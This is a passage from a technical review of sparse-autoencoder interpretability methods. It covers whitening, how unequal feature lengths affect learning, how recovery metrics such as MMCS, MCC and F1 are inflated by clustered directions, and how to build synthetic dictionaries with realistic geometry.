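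These results only partly test full whitening, because Delisle and Tan added a constant to every eigenvalue of the covariance to avoid dividing by tiny numbers. The constant was a ten-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue. On Qwen, this is about 300 times the average of the other eigenvalues, so the whitening map shrank the main axis and left the other axes nearly in their original proportions. That probably explains why it performed so much like bypass. On Gemma, the constant is slightly smaller than the average of the other eigenvalues, so whitening was most complete there. Gemma is also the only model on which content error rose, which fits the noise objection, but the rise was only about 1%.

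The same experiments suggest that the crowded axis in GPT-2's decoders may come from how SAEs handle spikes and not from how GPT-2 arranges its features. A single latent could reconstruct the main axis, but most of the TopK SAEs used dozens that each pointed partly along it and whose other components cancelled out. Different training runs used different latents for this. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on firing values to the GPT-2 SAE, the number of latents with a squared cosine between 0.01 and 0.3 to the main axis rose from 65 to 1,307, out of 3,072. Franco and colleagues found that the decoders of public GPT-2 SAEs also crowd along an axis, but their measurements don't show how many latents lean towards it. The explanation assumes that the two axes coincide.

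Dividing by noise variance instead of total variance would avoid amplifying the noise. BeFOND, the encoder-free method of Vafaii and colleagues, learns a noise variance for each coordinate from the reconstruction errors and divides by it when measuring the overlap between two latents. A coordinate that the dictionary explains well gets a large weight even if it varies a lot, while one with a lot of unexplained variation gets a small weight. Whitening can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the total variance. However, BeFOND corrects each coordinate separately, so it can't isolate a noisy direction spread over many coordinates.

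### When nearly all the variance lies in a few directions

Whitening helps most clearly in layers where a few directions carry almost all the variance. In the genomic model Evo1, 4 of 4,096 principal components (the perpendicular axes that whitening rescales) carry 99% of the variance. Simon and colleagues found that 96% of the latents in a TopK SAE on one of its layers were dead at initialisation. Centring reduced this to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. Whitening reduced the share at initialisation to zero.

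An extreme case shows why centring isn't enough. If all the variance lay along one axis, each latent's pre-activation would be its weight on that axis multiplied by the input's coordinate t. With 8,192 latents and k = 64, the same 64 latents would fire whenever t was positive, another 64 would fire whenever it was negative, and the remaining 98.4% would never fire. Evo1's variance lies along a few more directions, so more latents fire, but a latent that follows the same signal as a stronger one still peaks on the same inputs and ranks below it every time.

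Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation lowered the share of dead latents only from 73% to 49%, because the dominant directions are spread over many coordinates. Partial whitening did better. Simon and colleagues replaced each eigenvalue λ by λ^(1−α), so that α = 0 changes nothing and α = 1 is full whitening. Dead latents disappeared at an α of about 0.6. At that setting, an axis that had 1,000 times the variance of another still has about 16 times as much. The weaker axis grows about 8-fold relative to the stronger one, compared with 32-fold under full whitening. Partial whitening therefore gives much of the benefit for dead latents while amplifying noise less.

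These counts of living latents at random initialisation don't show that a whitened SAE learns better features from Evo1, and Simon and colleagues point out that high-variance directions may contain more of the structure worth decomposing. Active Subspace Initialization, an alternative by Wang and others, leaves the data and the loss unchanged and starts all latents in the space spanned by the high-variance directions. On Evo1 it worked only when Simon and colleagues used one or two directions, which puts the whole dictionary on a line or in a plane at the start of training.

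To decide which layers need whitening, Simon and colleagues compute the effective rank of the activations, which is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalue shares. A single large share affects it less than it affects D_eff. For the earlier dictionary with 10% of its squared length on one axis, the effective rank is about 546, while D_eff is 90. In Evo1 the effective rank is about 3. They recommend whitening when the effective rank falls below roughly 2% of the dimension. This threshold flags every layer in their table that needed whitening, but also three layers where centring alone left under 3% of latents dead.

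Language models were well above the threshold. Even in the worst layers, the effective rank was 46% of the dimension in GPT-2 and at least 31% in the Pythia models, and no latents were dead after centring alone. One axis holds 97% of the variance in GPT-2's unscaled activations, but Simon and colleagues first scaled every token's activation to a common length, which shrinks the spikes. Similarly, Delisle and Tan found that total and content error nearly agreed for OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs in the SAEs' normalised space, but differed by a factor of about 11 in the original space.

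## What changes when features have unequal lengths?

The length of a planted direction matters only because it changes the size of what the feature adds to the activations. A longer direction makes each firing easier to detect and raises the feature's energy, the average squared size of its contribution. Leaving out a low-energy feature adds little reconstruction error, so an SAE with too few latents tends to drop it or merge it into a stronger neighbour. Few tests vary length directly, and most of the evidence comes from tests that vary how often or how strongly features fire.

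### Length and strength are interchangeable

For any positive number α,

(α d_i)(c_i / α) = d_i c_i

You can lengthen a feature's direction without changing its contribution if you shrink its coefficients in proportion. A longer direction therefore means that a feature contributes more when active only if all features' coefficients are on the same scale.

An SAE can also halve a latent's firing values and double the length of its decoder direction without changing the output. If training penalizes firing values, the SAE could make the penalty almost vanish by repeating this. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) notes this ambiguity and suggests fixing the length of each decoder direction at one. A latent's firing value then has to represent the feature's length times its strength.

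Some measures of geometry also give misleading scores when lengths vary. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeated the early toy-model experiments and scored how many dimensions each feature takes up, but with ‖w_i‖² in the numerator instead of the usual ‖w_i‖⁴. The two formulas agree for unit vectors. For a direction of length about a millionth, Bal's formula can give 1, while the usual one gives almost 0. In a model with 160 features in 20 dimensions, Bal got a score of 0.08 at a squared length of 1.4 and treated this as a sign of a separate, "diffuse" way of sharing space. The usual formula would give about 0.11, close to the 0.125 of a perfectly even arrangement.

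### The cost of leaving a feature out

For a feature that fires with probability p_i,

energy = p_i × (mean squared strength when active) × ‖d_i‖²

This is the squared error that an SAE without biases adds by ignoring a feature perpendicular to all the others. A decoder bias can supply the feature's average contribution, which reduces the error slightly when the feature is rare.

Suppose two perpendicular features have lengths 1 and 3, and each fires independently on 10% of inputs with strength 1. Ignoring the short feature adds 0.1 to the mean squared error, and ignoring the long one adds 0.9. With a bias, these fall to 0.09 and 0.81. The long feature adds nine times as much error in both cases, so an SAE with a single latent does best to use it for that feature. This would still be the best choice if the long feature fired only a fifth as often as the short one.

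A feature's length, like its firing frequency, also affects how fast an SAE learns it. Under plain gradient descent, the SAE learns the long feature nine times as fast as the short one.

The extreme case is Bal's toy model, which was trained to store 32 features in 8 dimensions with a loss that gave each feature 10% less weight than the one before. Training shrank the directions of the ten least important features almost to zero, so no SAE could find them in the activations. Bal scores SAEs only on the other 22. An SAE that recovered all 22 would score 100% by this rule and 69% if all 32 counted.

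### Penalties, thresholds and TopK

Suppose a feature contributes g to the activation, where g is its length times its strength, and one latent with the right direction fires with value f. A penalty of λ on each unit of firing gives the loss (g − f)² + λf, which is smallest at

f = g − λ/2

or at zero if g is below λ/2. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, by Wright and Sharkey, derives the same result with λD/2, because its loss averages the squared error over the D coordinates. Every feature loses the same absolute amount, so short features lose a larger share.

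| Penalty λ | Firing value, length 1 | Firing value, length 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 (25% lost) | 2.75 (8% lost) |
| 1 | 0.5 (50% lost) | 2.5 (17% lost) |
| 2 | 0 (silent) | 2 (33% lost) |

The shrinkage affects only the firing value. The decoder can still point in exactly the right direction, so MMCS and MCC don't fall until the short feature disappears.

Researchers measure shrinkage by freezing the decoder and the set of active latents, then refitting the firing values to minimise reconstruction error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that refitting raised the values on average in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty. Bal found that refitting raised the values by 22.5% in a ReLU SAE and lowered them by 0.05% in a TopK SAE.

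Repairs made after training help short features less than long ones. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) keeps the encoder fixed and retrains the decoder with a scale factor for each latent. This can't recover a feature that the penalty has pushed to zero. It also can't fully correct a feature whose strength varies, because the penalty subtracts a constant from the activation while the scale factor multiplies it. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) separates detecting whether a feature is active from estimating its strength, and applies the penalty only to detection. That removes the bias in the estimate, but a short feature is still detected only if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

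A penalty on the number of active latents, as in JumpReLU, produces a threshold instead. If each active latent adds λ to the loss, firing lowers the total loss only when g² exceeds λ. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, but the penalty is the same for every latent, so it pushes the thresholds for isolated features towards the same value, √λ. With strengths spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 and a threshold of 1, a latent for the short feature misses half of that feature's firings, and a latent for the long feature misses none. BatchTopK has a similar effect, because its users usually replace the batch rule with one threshold for all latents after training.

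In a TopK SAE, short features also have to compete with interference from long ones. For example, suppose a random dictionary the size of SynthSAEBench has 34 features active at strength 1, and the encoder reads along the planted directions and keeps the 34 largest readings. If all features have length 1, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.21, and the SAE selects about 30 of the 34 active features. If half the active features have length 3, the standard deviation rises to 0.47. The SAE then selects all the long features but only about one in six of the short ones, because most of the remaining places go to inactive latents whose readings are large by chance. Matching pursuit should do better here, since it subtracts the long features before selecting the short ones.

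Two features with equal energy can therefore differ greatly in difficulty. A feature of length 3 that fires on 1% of inputs has the same energy as one of length 1 that fires on 9%, but the longer one is easier under all these firing rules.

### A short feature beside a long one

When two features have similar directions and equal lengths and never fire together, a latent that merges them lies halfway between them. If their lengths differ, the latent lies closer to the longer feature. The table assumes a cosine of 0.9 and equal firing rates and strengths.

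| Lengths | Angle from merged latent to first feature | Angle to second feature | Energy lost, first feature | Energy lost, second feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 12.9° | 12.9° | 5% | 5% |
| 3 and 1 | 2.3° | 23.5° | 0.2% | 16% |

In the second row, the latent is almost exactly the long feature, and it also fires for the short one. Giving the short feature its own latent would save about a sixth as much as it would if the feature were isolated. An SAE with too few latents will therefore often leave the short feature merged with the long one, even when it would give an isolated feature of the same length its own latent.

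Length has a similar effect when features fire together and the SAE is allowed too few active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that a low L0 favours mixed latents for any feature strengths, but their worked example sets both strengths to 1. In that example, feature 1 fires alone as often as it fires with feature 2. With the second latent fixed at feature 2, the best first latent tilts 32° towards feature 2. If feature 1 is three times as long, the tilt is only 10°. The long feature's latent then contains less of the short feature, which contributes little to any latent on inputs where both fire.

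Absorption can hide a short child feature almost completely. Suppose a parent has length 3, its child has length 1, their directions are perpendicular and their strengths are both 1. If u_parent and u_child are the unit vectors along these two directions, the child latent that replaces both on shared inputs has the direction

(3 u_parent + u_child) / √10

One latent has a cosine of 0.95 with the parent and 0.32 with the child. A researcher who matched each latent to its closest planted direction would count two latents for the parent and none for the child, and would probably conclude that the parent feature had split.

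*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* describes "partial absorption", which occurs when feature strengths vary from input to input. The parent feature's latent sometimes fires weakly when it should be fully active and sometimes doesn't fire at all. If the features have equal lengths, the absorbing encoder computes the parent's strength minus the child's. The parent latent therefore fires at 0.4 when the parent's strength is 1.2 and the child's is 0.8, but doesn't fire when those strengths are swapped.

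### Tests that vary strength or frequency

None of the large synthetic tests uses directions of different lengths. Korznikov and colleagues use unit vectors and draw every feature's strength from the same log-normal distribution, so only firing frequency differs between features. *Sparse but Wrong* also varies only frequency in a test with 50 unit-length features and 25 latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expected the SAE to keep the 25 most frequent features, as the energy argument implies. The latents were cleanest when the L0 was near 7.6, the average number of those 25 features active at once, but they still mixed in some of the rarer features.

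In SynthSAEBench, too, energy varies mainly through frequency, which changes it by a factor of 800, while differences in average strength change it by a factor of only 1.6. For length alone to produce an 800-fold difference, some directions would have to be 28 times as long as others.

The closest evidence is an ablation by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. They gave every feature the same standard deviation in firing strength and raised it from 0.5 to 10, with all SAEs at an L0 of 25. MCC rose, while F1 and explained variance fell. They suggest that large variation makes feature directions more prominent but leaves many weak firings that an SAE can't distinguish from interference.

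Raising the standard deviation of firing strength makes each feature vary more from one firing to the next, but it does not make some features consistently stronger than others. With an average strength of 4.5, raising the standard deviation from 0.5 to 10 multiplies the energy of nearly all features by about 4.7. It also concentrates that energy in fewer firings. The strongest tenth of a feature's firings supply about half its energy at a standard deviation of 10, compared with about a seventh at 0.5. Each feature behaves more like one that fires rarely but strongly, which fits the rise in MCC.

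Part of the fall in F1 probably comes from the labels. The generator sets negative strengths to zero, and at a standard deviation of 10 this happens to about a third of firings. The benchmark still labels those features active, although they add nothing to the activation. A detector that caught every nonzero firing and made no false alarms would have a recall of about 0.67 and an F1 of about 0.80.

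The ablation therefore can't show whether SAEs neglect features that are always weak. This would be easy to test in SynthSAEBench, because the generator accepts a different average strength for each feature, which is equivalent to a different length.

### Which errors does the loss count?

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, compare the loss that an SAE minimises with the error in the coefficients, which is what a researcher cares about. Let e be the list of differences between the true coefficients and the SAE's firing values. If the decoder contains the planted directions, the reconstruction error is **D**e, so

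reconstruction loss − coefficient loss = average of eᵀ(**D**ᵀ**D** − I)e

The off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix **D**ᵀ**D** let coefficient errors cancel. In one example, two features have opposite unit directions and strengths 1.0 and 0.8. Their sum is 0.2 along the first direction, so the SAE outputs coefficients of 0.2 and 0. Both coefficients are wrong by 0.8, yet the reconstruction is perfect. If the first feature has length 3 instead, the sum is 2.2 along its direction, and the SAE misses the short feature on nearly every input where both fire.

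The diagonal entries of the Gram matrix are the squared lengths of the features, so the same coefficient error adds nine times as much to the squared reconstruction error for a feature of length 3 as for one of length 1. Cui and colleagues' proofs don't cover this case, because they assume unit lengths. They show that when features are so rare that only one fires at a time, and no two directions have a positive cosine, the planted dictionary is the unique best solution, with its transpose as the encoder. This solution fails for a direction of length 3, because the encoder would return 9 for a strength of 1 and the decoder would output a vector of length 27 when the activation has length 3. Scaling the dictionary's directions to length one restores the result, and the SAE then recovers each feature's strength multiplied by its length.

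They propose reducing the gap by weighting the reconstruction error of each activation coordinate, with larger weights on coordinates that few features share. Since the dictionary is unknown, they use the coordinate's variance, raised to a power α, as a sign of little sharing. But the covariance formula suggests that higher variance is a sign of more sharing. When features are independent and have equal energy, each extra feature that uses a coordinate adds to its variance. In the example above, the coordinate with two opposite features has twice the variance of one with a single feature.

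Variance weights also exaggerate differences in length. If the two features of lengths 1 and 3 lie along separate coordinates and α is 1, the weights have a ratio of 9. Because the weights are squared, missing the long feature adds 729 times as much loss as missing the short one, instead of 9 times as much. An SAE with too few latents would be even less likely to learn the short feature.

Their experiments don't test this. The synthetic experiment has 200 features in 20 dimensions, with directions from a trained toy model, and varies only how often features fire. Weighting reduced the coefficient error when features fired often and left the reconstruction error about the same. On Pythia-160M, it added an average of 3.8 percentage points, over 12 layers, to the score for how well a language model could explain each latent. Whitening does the opposite by giving more weight to low-variance directions,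 and it also improved some scores for SAEs on Pythia-160M. Such gains are therefore weak evidence about how an SAE should treat short features.

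## How should a recovery score be read when directions are uneven?

The usual recovery scores compare directions by cosine, so they rise when planted directions lie close together, even if the SAE has not separated the features. In a random 768-dimensional dictionary, a latent has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.95 with a planted direction by accident, but in a tight cluster it can reach that value by learning only the cluster's average.

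### How closeness raises cosines

Take two unit directions d_1 and d_2 with cosine c, and a merged latent that points along their sum. The sum has length √(2 + 2c) and an inner product of 1 + c with d_1, so the latent's cosine with each direction is

(1 + c) / √(2 + 2c) = √((1 + c) / 2)

If a merged latent lies halfway between two directions with cosine similarity c, its cosine similarity with each direction exceeds 0.8 once c is above 0.28, and 0.9 once c is above 0.62. A threshold of 0.8 allows an error of up to about 37°, so one latent can count as recovering two directions almost 74° apart.

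If g directions all have pairwise cosine c, a latent along their average has cosine √((1 + (g − 1)c) / g) with each of them. The table gives the value of c above which that single latent counts as recovering all g directions.

| Directions merged | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Very many | 0.64 | 0.81 |

The last row also covers global crowding. Suppose every direction has 64% of its squared length along one shared axis u, so that d_i = 0.8u + 0.6e_i with the e_i spread out at random. A latent along u then has a cosine of 0.8 with every planted direction. If the share were 65%, this one latent would raise the recovery rate at a cosine threshold of 0.8 to 100%, whatever the other latents had learned.

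Even when directions are random, one latent can sometimes count as recovering two features. In SynthSAEBench, a typical direction has a cosine of 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, so a latent halfway between them would have a cosine of 0.76 with each, which is below the threshold. But Korznikov and colleagues used 100 dimensions, where the nearest neighbour on the positive side has a cosine of about 0.35. A latent halfway between those two directions would have a cosine of 0.82 with each and count for both.

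### What each score depends on

The same mistake affects the scores differently. Suppose the dictionary contains two directions with a cosine of 0.8, the two features are equally frequent and never fire together, and the SAE has two latents. The table compares four things the SAE might learn.

| What the two latents learn | MMCS | MCC | Recovery rate at 0.9 | Mean firing F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
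| The two planted directions | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Their sum and their difference | 0.95 | 0.63 | 100% | 0.33 or 0.83 |
| Their sum, twice | 0.95 | 0.95 | 100% | 0.67 |
| One exactly, with the other latent dead and perpendicular to both | 0.90 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |

MMCS can match the sum latent to both features, so it barely distinguishes the first three rows. In the second row, MCC must match one feature to the difference latent, with a cosine of only 0.32, and the average falls to 0.63. In the third row, each feature can be matched to its own merged latent, and MCC is back at 0.95. One-to-one matching prevents the reuse of a latent, but it doesn't correct for directions being close to each other.

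The recovery rate has the same weakness as MMCS, and it also counts a feature just below the threshold as a complete miss. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) counts a feature as matched at a cosine of 0.95. Across ten experimental settings, the average matched share was between 0 and 3.6%, while the median best cosine ranged from 0.47 to 0.73. The matched share was therefore near zero for very different dictionaries.

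Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report uniqueness. They find the planted direction closest to each latent, count the different directions found, and divide by the number of latents. Uniqueness is lower when several latents match the same feature, but it doesn't measure how close the matches are. A random decoder with 4,096 latents would match about 3,620 different features out of 16,384, for a uniqueness of 0.88. In the two middle rows of the table, every latent is equally close to both directions, so rounding error determines whether uniqueness is 0.5 or 1. The same tie produces the two F1 values in the second row.

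Firing F1 detects merging that does not show up in cosines. A latent that merges g equally frequent features that never fire together has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/g, so its F1 is 2/(g + 1). If it merges the features for ten dog breeds, with pairwise cosines of 0.9, its F1 is 0.18, although its cosine with each breed's feature is 0.95.

F1 fails in the opposite case, when the merged features usually fire together. Suppose two features each fire on 10% of inputs, and 80% of each one's firings coincide with the other's. A latent that fires for either has a precision of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.91, which is higher than any SAE reached on SynthSAEBench. If the features' directions are perpendicular, the latent's cosine of 0.71 with each of them reveals the merging. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, both scores are high. Prieto and colleagues found that small models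 tend to represent words that occur together with similar directions, so a test with realistic geometry may contain many such pairs.

Mean F1 also averages over latents rather than features, so an SAE whose latents all matched the few easiest features could score close to 1.

### The same inflation in firing values

Some researchers compute an MCC from firing values instead. They correlate each latent's values with each feature's true coefficients over a set of test inputs, then match latents to features by the size of the correlation. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, examined this version without training any models. They built artificial representations of known quality, usually with 5 true factors and 1,000 samples, so any misleading score had to come from the metric.

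Representations that mixed the true factors could score as high as 0.97 when those factors were correlated. If two coefficients have equal variance and correlation r, their sum has a correlation of √((1 + r)/2) with each, by the same algebra as for directions. Scores based on firing values can therefore be inflated by the correlation between factors, much as scores based on directions can be inflated by the angle between them.

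Joshi and colleagues find that for m latents unrelated to the factors, the score grows like √(2 ln m / n), where n is the number of test samples. The chance level for directions follows the same formula, with the dimension D in place of n. With 16,384 latents, the chance level of the score is about 0.14 for 1,000 samples and 0.014 for 100,000. More samples don't lower the chance level for directions, because D is fixed.

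They also dropped factors on purpose, and one widely used metric, which measures whether each latent matters for only one factor, still gave a perfect score with nine of the ten factors missing. The same objection applies to mean F1.

Their work suggests testing on data that differs from the training data. For example, the 2025 paper *From Isolation to Entanglement* picks the latent that best matches each concept on training data, then scores it on test data in which the concepts vary independently. This takes almost no work with synthetic activations, since the experimenter controls the generator. For the pair of features above that usually fire together, independent firing would lower the merged latent's F1 from 0.91 to 0.69.

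### Two percentages on different scales

Korznikov and colleagues report that most SAEs recover 7–9% of planted features, and 43% at best, when firing frequencies vary. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reports MCCs of 0.56 to 0.79 for SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench. Shi and colleagues caution that these figures come from different generators, architectures and matching rules, and so are not one recovery rate. The higher MCCs therefore do not show that Chanin's SAEs did better.

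The first figure is a share of all planted directions, and the second is an average cosine over the 4,096 matched pairs. An untrained random decoder scores 0% on the first and about 0.15 on the second.

Applying both rules to the same decoders shows how far apart they are. The table takes two imaginary decoders of 4,096 latents on SynthSAEBench.

| Decoder | MCC | Recovery rate at 0.8 | MMCS |
|---|---|---|---|
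| Exact copies of 4,096 planted directions | 1 | 25% | 0.35 |
| Each latent merges four nearly perpendicular directions | 0.5 | 0% | 0.5 |

A decoder with no errors recovers 25% of the features by the rule of Korznikov and colleagues, because the other 75% have no latent. MMCS, averaged over planted directions, is higher for the merged decoder than for this one. Every feature in the merged decoder has a latent at a cosine similarity of 0.5, while three quarters of the features in the first row have only chance neighbours, at about 0.13. A narrow SAE therefore shouldn't be judged by an average over all planted directions, and an MCC should always be reported with the number of pairs it averages over.

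### Direction and firing disagree about the best L0

Chanin's May 2026 paper audits SAEBench, whose tests can only measure recovery indirectly because nobody knows a language model's features. To check these tests, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, five types at seven values of L0 from 15 to 45, and compared their test scores with their MCC and F1.

The two ground-truth scores disagreed. As L0 increased, F1 fell steadily for four of the five SAE types and peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30 for Matryoshka SAEs, while MCC rose gently or levelled off. Someone choosing an L0 by F1 would usually take the lowest value tested, and someone using MCC would go much higher. Chanin explains that F1 penalises latents that fire too often, while MCC does not as long as the encoder can still detect the feature. The explanation for MCC is odd, because MCC as defined uses only decoder directions and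 doesn't depend on the encoder. A higher L0 also reduces the mixing that occurs when too few latents are allowed to fire, which probably contributes to the rise in MCC.

The audit also included an oracle, an SAE with the 4,096 most frequent planted directions as its decoder and the true coefficients as its firing values. Its MCC and F1 are 1 by construction. The oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal, one of the SAEBench scores. This test deletes the ten latents most associated with an unwanted concept to remove a classifier's bias. The oracle keeps each feature in a single latent, so nine of the ten deletions are wasted or harmful, which may be why it scored badly. When Chanin deleted 500 latents instead, the rank correlation between this score and MCC was −0.64.

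Classification accuracy from a few latents tracked MCC better, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.87 for features within the SAE's range. But with 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE classified single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their MCCs differed by more than 0.2.

A control on a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B shows why firing and direction need separate scores. Chanin shuffled the decoder so that every latent kept its firing pattern but received another latent's direction. Classification accuracy was 0.857, compared with 0.858 for the intact SAE, and the score for how well a language model could describe the latents didn't change. The score on a test that edits facts through the decoder fell from 0.697 to 0.290. By contrast, MCC can't detect wrong firing patterns, because shuffling the encoder wouldn't change it.

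Because SynthSAEBench's directions are random, the rank correlations could look quite different in a clustered dictionary.

### A matching direction on a silent latent

Bal tested whether a latent with the right direction also has the right effect, using a toy model that stores 32 features in 8 dimensions. For each of the 22 features that the model represents well, Bal switched the matching latent off or forced it on and checked whether the effect was specific to that feature. Direction match and causal specificity correlated at 0.66.

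The exceptions are more informative than the correlation. In a deliberately weak SAE, 17 of the 22 features had a matching latent that never fired when the feature appeared on its own. In the best SAE, a TopK model with four active latents, this happened for 2 of the 22. One of the silent latents in the weak SAE had a cosine of 0.92 with its feature, above the 0.90 that Bal treats as recovery.

This evidence is thin because the model is tiny, each configuration has three random seeds, and the high failure count comes from an SAE chosen to be poor. High cosine matches also arise easily by chance in eight dimensions, where even 32 random directions would give each feature a closest match of about 0.74. A silent match may not mean that the SAE missed the feature. If two latents lie near the same planted direction, the closer one may be dead while the other fires for the feature, and matching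 by cosine picks the dead one. The failure is still real, and no score based only on directions can detect it.

### A procedure for reading a score

**1. Chance level on the planted geometry.** The usual baseline is a decoder with uniformly random directions. Its expected best cosine with a planted direction doesn't depend on how the planted directions are arranged, because a uniform latent is equally likely to point in any direction. This makes the baseline too easy to beat when the dictionary is uneven. A better baseline is a decoder whose directions are newly drawn from the generator that made the planted dictionary, so that it matches the dictionary's overall shape but has learned no individual feature. The table gives this decoder's MMCS for 16,384 features and 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions.

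| Planted directions | Uniform random decoder | Fresh directions, same geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| One shared axis holds 10% of squared length | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| One shared axis holds 64% | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Clusters of ten, pairwise cosine 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.91 |

An MMCS of 0.95 is 94% of the way from chance to perfect in the first row, but less than halfway in the last row.

Korznikov and colleagues make a similar correction on real activations. They calculate that a uniformly random decoder of 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions has a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ of containing a latent within a cosine of 0.8 of a given direction. This calculation doesn't apply to a decoder that has picked up the overall shape of the data, so they also drew random directions from a Gaussian with the covariance of the activations. With the decoder frozen at these directions, a BatchTopK SAE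 on Gemma-2-2B explained 57% of the variance, compared with 43% for uniform directions and 85% for a fully trained SAE. In a synthetic test, the experimenter can match the random baseline to the planted directions themselves, which is better because activation covariance also reflects the coefficients.

**2. Matching should be one to one, with results at more than one threshold.** *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compares SAEs with each other using three matching rules that would work equally well with a planted dictionary. The loosest counts any feature whose best match is above the threshold. A greedy rule pairs the most similar features first and uses each latent once. The strictest counts a pair only if each is the other's nearest neighbour, so a latent that merges ten features can count for at most one of them. The paper gives results at five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9.

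A large gap between the loosest and strictest recovery rates is a sign of merging. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) measures merging more directly. It plants features in pairs, one for a concept in images and one for the same concept in text, and reports the share of pairs that the SAE assigns to a single latent. The same measure could be applied to a clustered dictionary by pairing each feature with its nearest neighbour.

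Researchers can also match latents by their encoder vectors and check whether the decoder vectors give the same pairs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this between two SAEs and warns that agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A latent can have the same partner in both matchings even when the cosines are only moderate.

**3. Results should be broken down by cluster and by energy.** Isolated features can keep the average high even when the SAE merges clustered ones. If half the features are isolated and recovered exactly, and the rest form pairs at a cosine of 0.8 that the SAE has merged, MMCS is 0.97 and the recovery rate at a threshold of 0.9 is 100%. For clustered features, the margin is more useful than the cosine. The margin is the latent's cosine with its matched feature minus its cosine with the nearest other member of the cluster. It is 0 for an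 evenly merged latent and 1 − c for an exact one, where c is the cosine between the two features. At c = 0.9 even a perfect latent has a margin of only 0.1, so small errors matter.

Weighting a recovery score by energy can completely change how well an SAE appears to do. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, the TopK SAE recovered 43% of features, mostly the frequent ones, which probably supply nearly all the energy. You can't tell from the score alone whether that SAE did well, because the rare, weak features it missed could be noise to the researcher or the reason for the study.

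**4. Recomputing the cosines after whitening helps distinguish exact matches from merged latents.** An exact match stays exact under any invertible linear map because the map changes the latent and the planted direction in the same way, whereas a merged latent's cosine usually changes. In the dictionary where one axis holds 64% of the squared length, a latent along that axis has a cosine of 0.8 with every feature before whitening and 0.04 after it, if the features are independent and equally strong. The experimenter can avoid sampling error by calculating the whitening map from the planted directions and coefficient covariance.

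This check works when much of the dictionary shares the crowding, but not for small clusters. For a cluster of 500 features with pairwise cosines of 0.9 in a dictionary of 16,384, the merged latent's score falls from 0.95 to 0.53. For a cluster of ten, it falls only to 0.93. A drop doesn't prove merging, because whitening also enlarges small errors along directions with little variance.

**5. Firing accuracy on two sets of inputs helps in interpreting a direction score.** One set should match the statistics of the training data, and the other should have features that fire independently. A latent that has separated its feature has a similar F1 on both sets, provided the number of active features stays the same. A latent that merges features which usually fire together scores well on the first set and worse on the second. Parent and child features are an exception, because the SAE may never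 have been meant to handle a child without its parent.

In a tight cluster, matching by direction can pair a latent with the wrong feature. If the directions for "beagle" and "poodle" have a cosine of 0.9, a latent that tilts 13° from "beagle" towards "poodle" is closer to "poodle". Even if it detects beagles perfectly, it is then scored against "poodle", and its F1 is 0 if the two features never fire together. Matching once by direction and once by firing exposes such cases, and the latents on which the two matchings disagree are worth inspecting by hand.

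## How can a synthetic dictionary be given realistic geometry?

Researchers can give a planted dictionary uneven geometry by changing only the directions d_i, and sometimes the offset b, while keeping the features' firing pattern and strengths the same. Each construction below controls a different property, and researchers have trained SAEs on only some of these constructions.

| Construction | Free parameters | Property it controls | Published SAE results |
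|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster centres plus offsets | Cluster size, cosine between siblings | Nearest-neighbour cosine ρ_mm | None known with more features than dimensions |
| Parent plus child offsets | Children per parent, offset size, firing probability | Closeness within a family | Yes, for single families |
| Random vectors with a chosen spectrum | Share of squared length on each axis | Effective dimension D_eff | None known |
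| Shared axis | Share of squared length on that axis | D_eff and the average cosine | None known |
| Constant offset | Outlier severity γ | Average activation | Yes |
| Directions from a small network | Training data, width, weight decay | Whether neighbours fire together | Only for independent features |
| Curved shapes | Number and type of shapes | Dimensions per feature | Yes |

### Clusters and families

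A cluster dictionary takes three steps:

1. Draw a random unit vector m for each cluster.
2. For each feature in the cluster, draw a unit vector e_i perpendicular to m and to the cluster's other offsets.
3. Set d_i = √c m + √(1 − c) e_i.

Any two features in a cluster then have a cosine of exactly c, so ρ_mm is c whenever c is well above the chance level. Larger clusters leave ρ_mm alone but lower D_eff, because the mean squared cosine for clusters of size g is about

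(1 + (g − 1)c²)/N + 1/D

and D_eff is one divided by this. The clustering test by Costa and colleagues had no superposition.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, used the same geometry to study families of features. Their child directions are

u_i = v + α r_i

where v is a unit vector for the parent and the r_i are unit vectors perpendicular to v and to one another. Two children have a cosine of 1/(1 + α²), which is 0.5 at α = 1 and 0.9 at α = 1/3. Each child fires independently. The parent never fires alone, so v is the centre of a cluster and not a planted feature.

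When k children are active, an SAE can reconstruct the activation exactly with k latents, or use one latent along v and leave a squared error of α²k. If every active latent adds λ to the loss, the single latent is cheaper when

λ > α²k / (k − 1)

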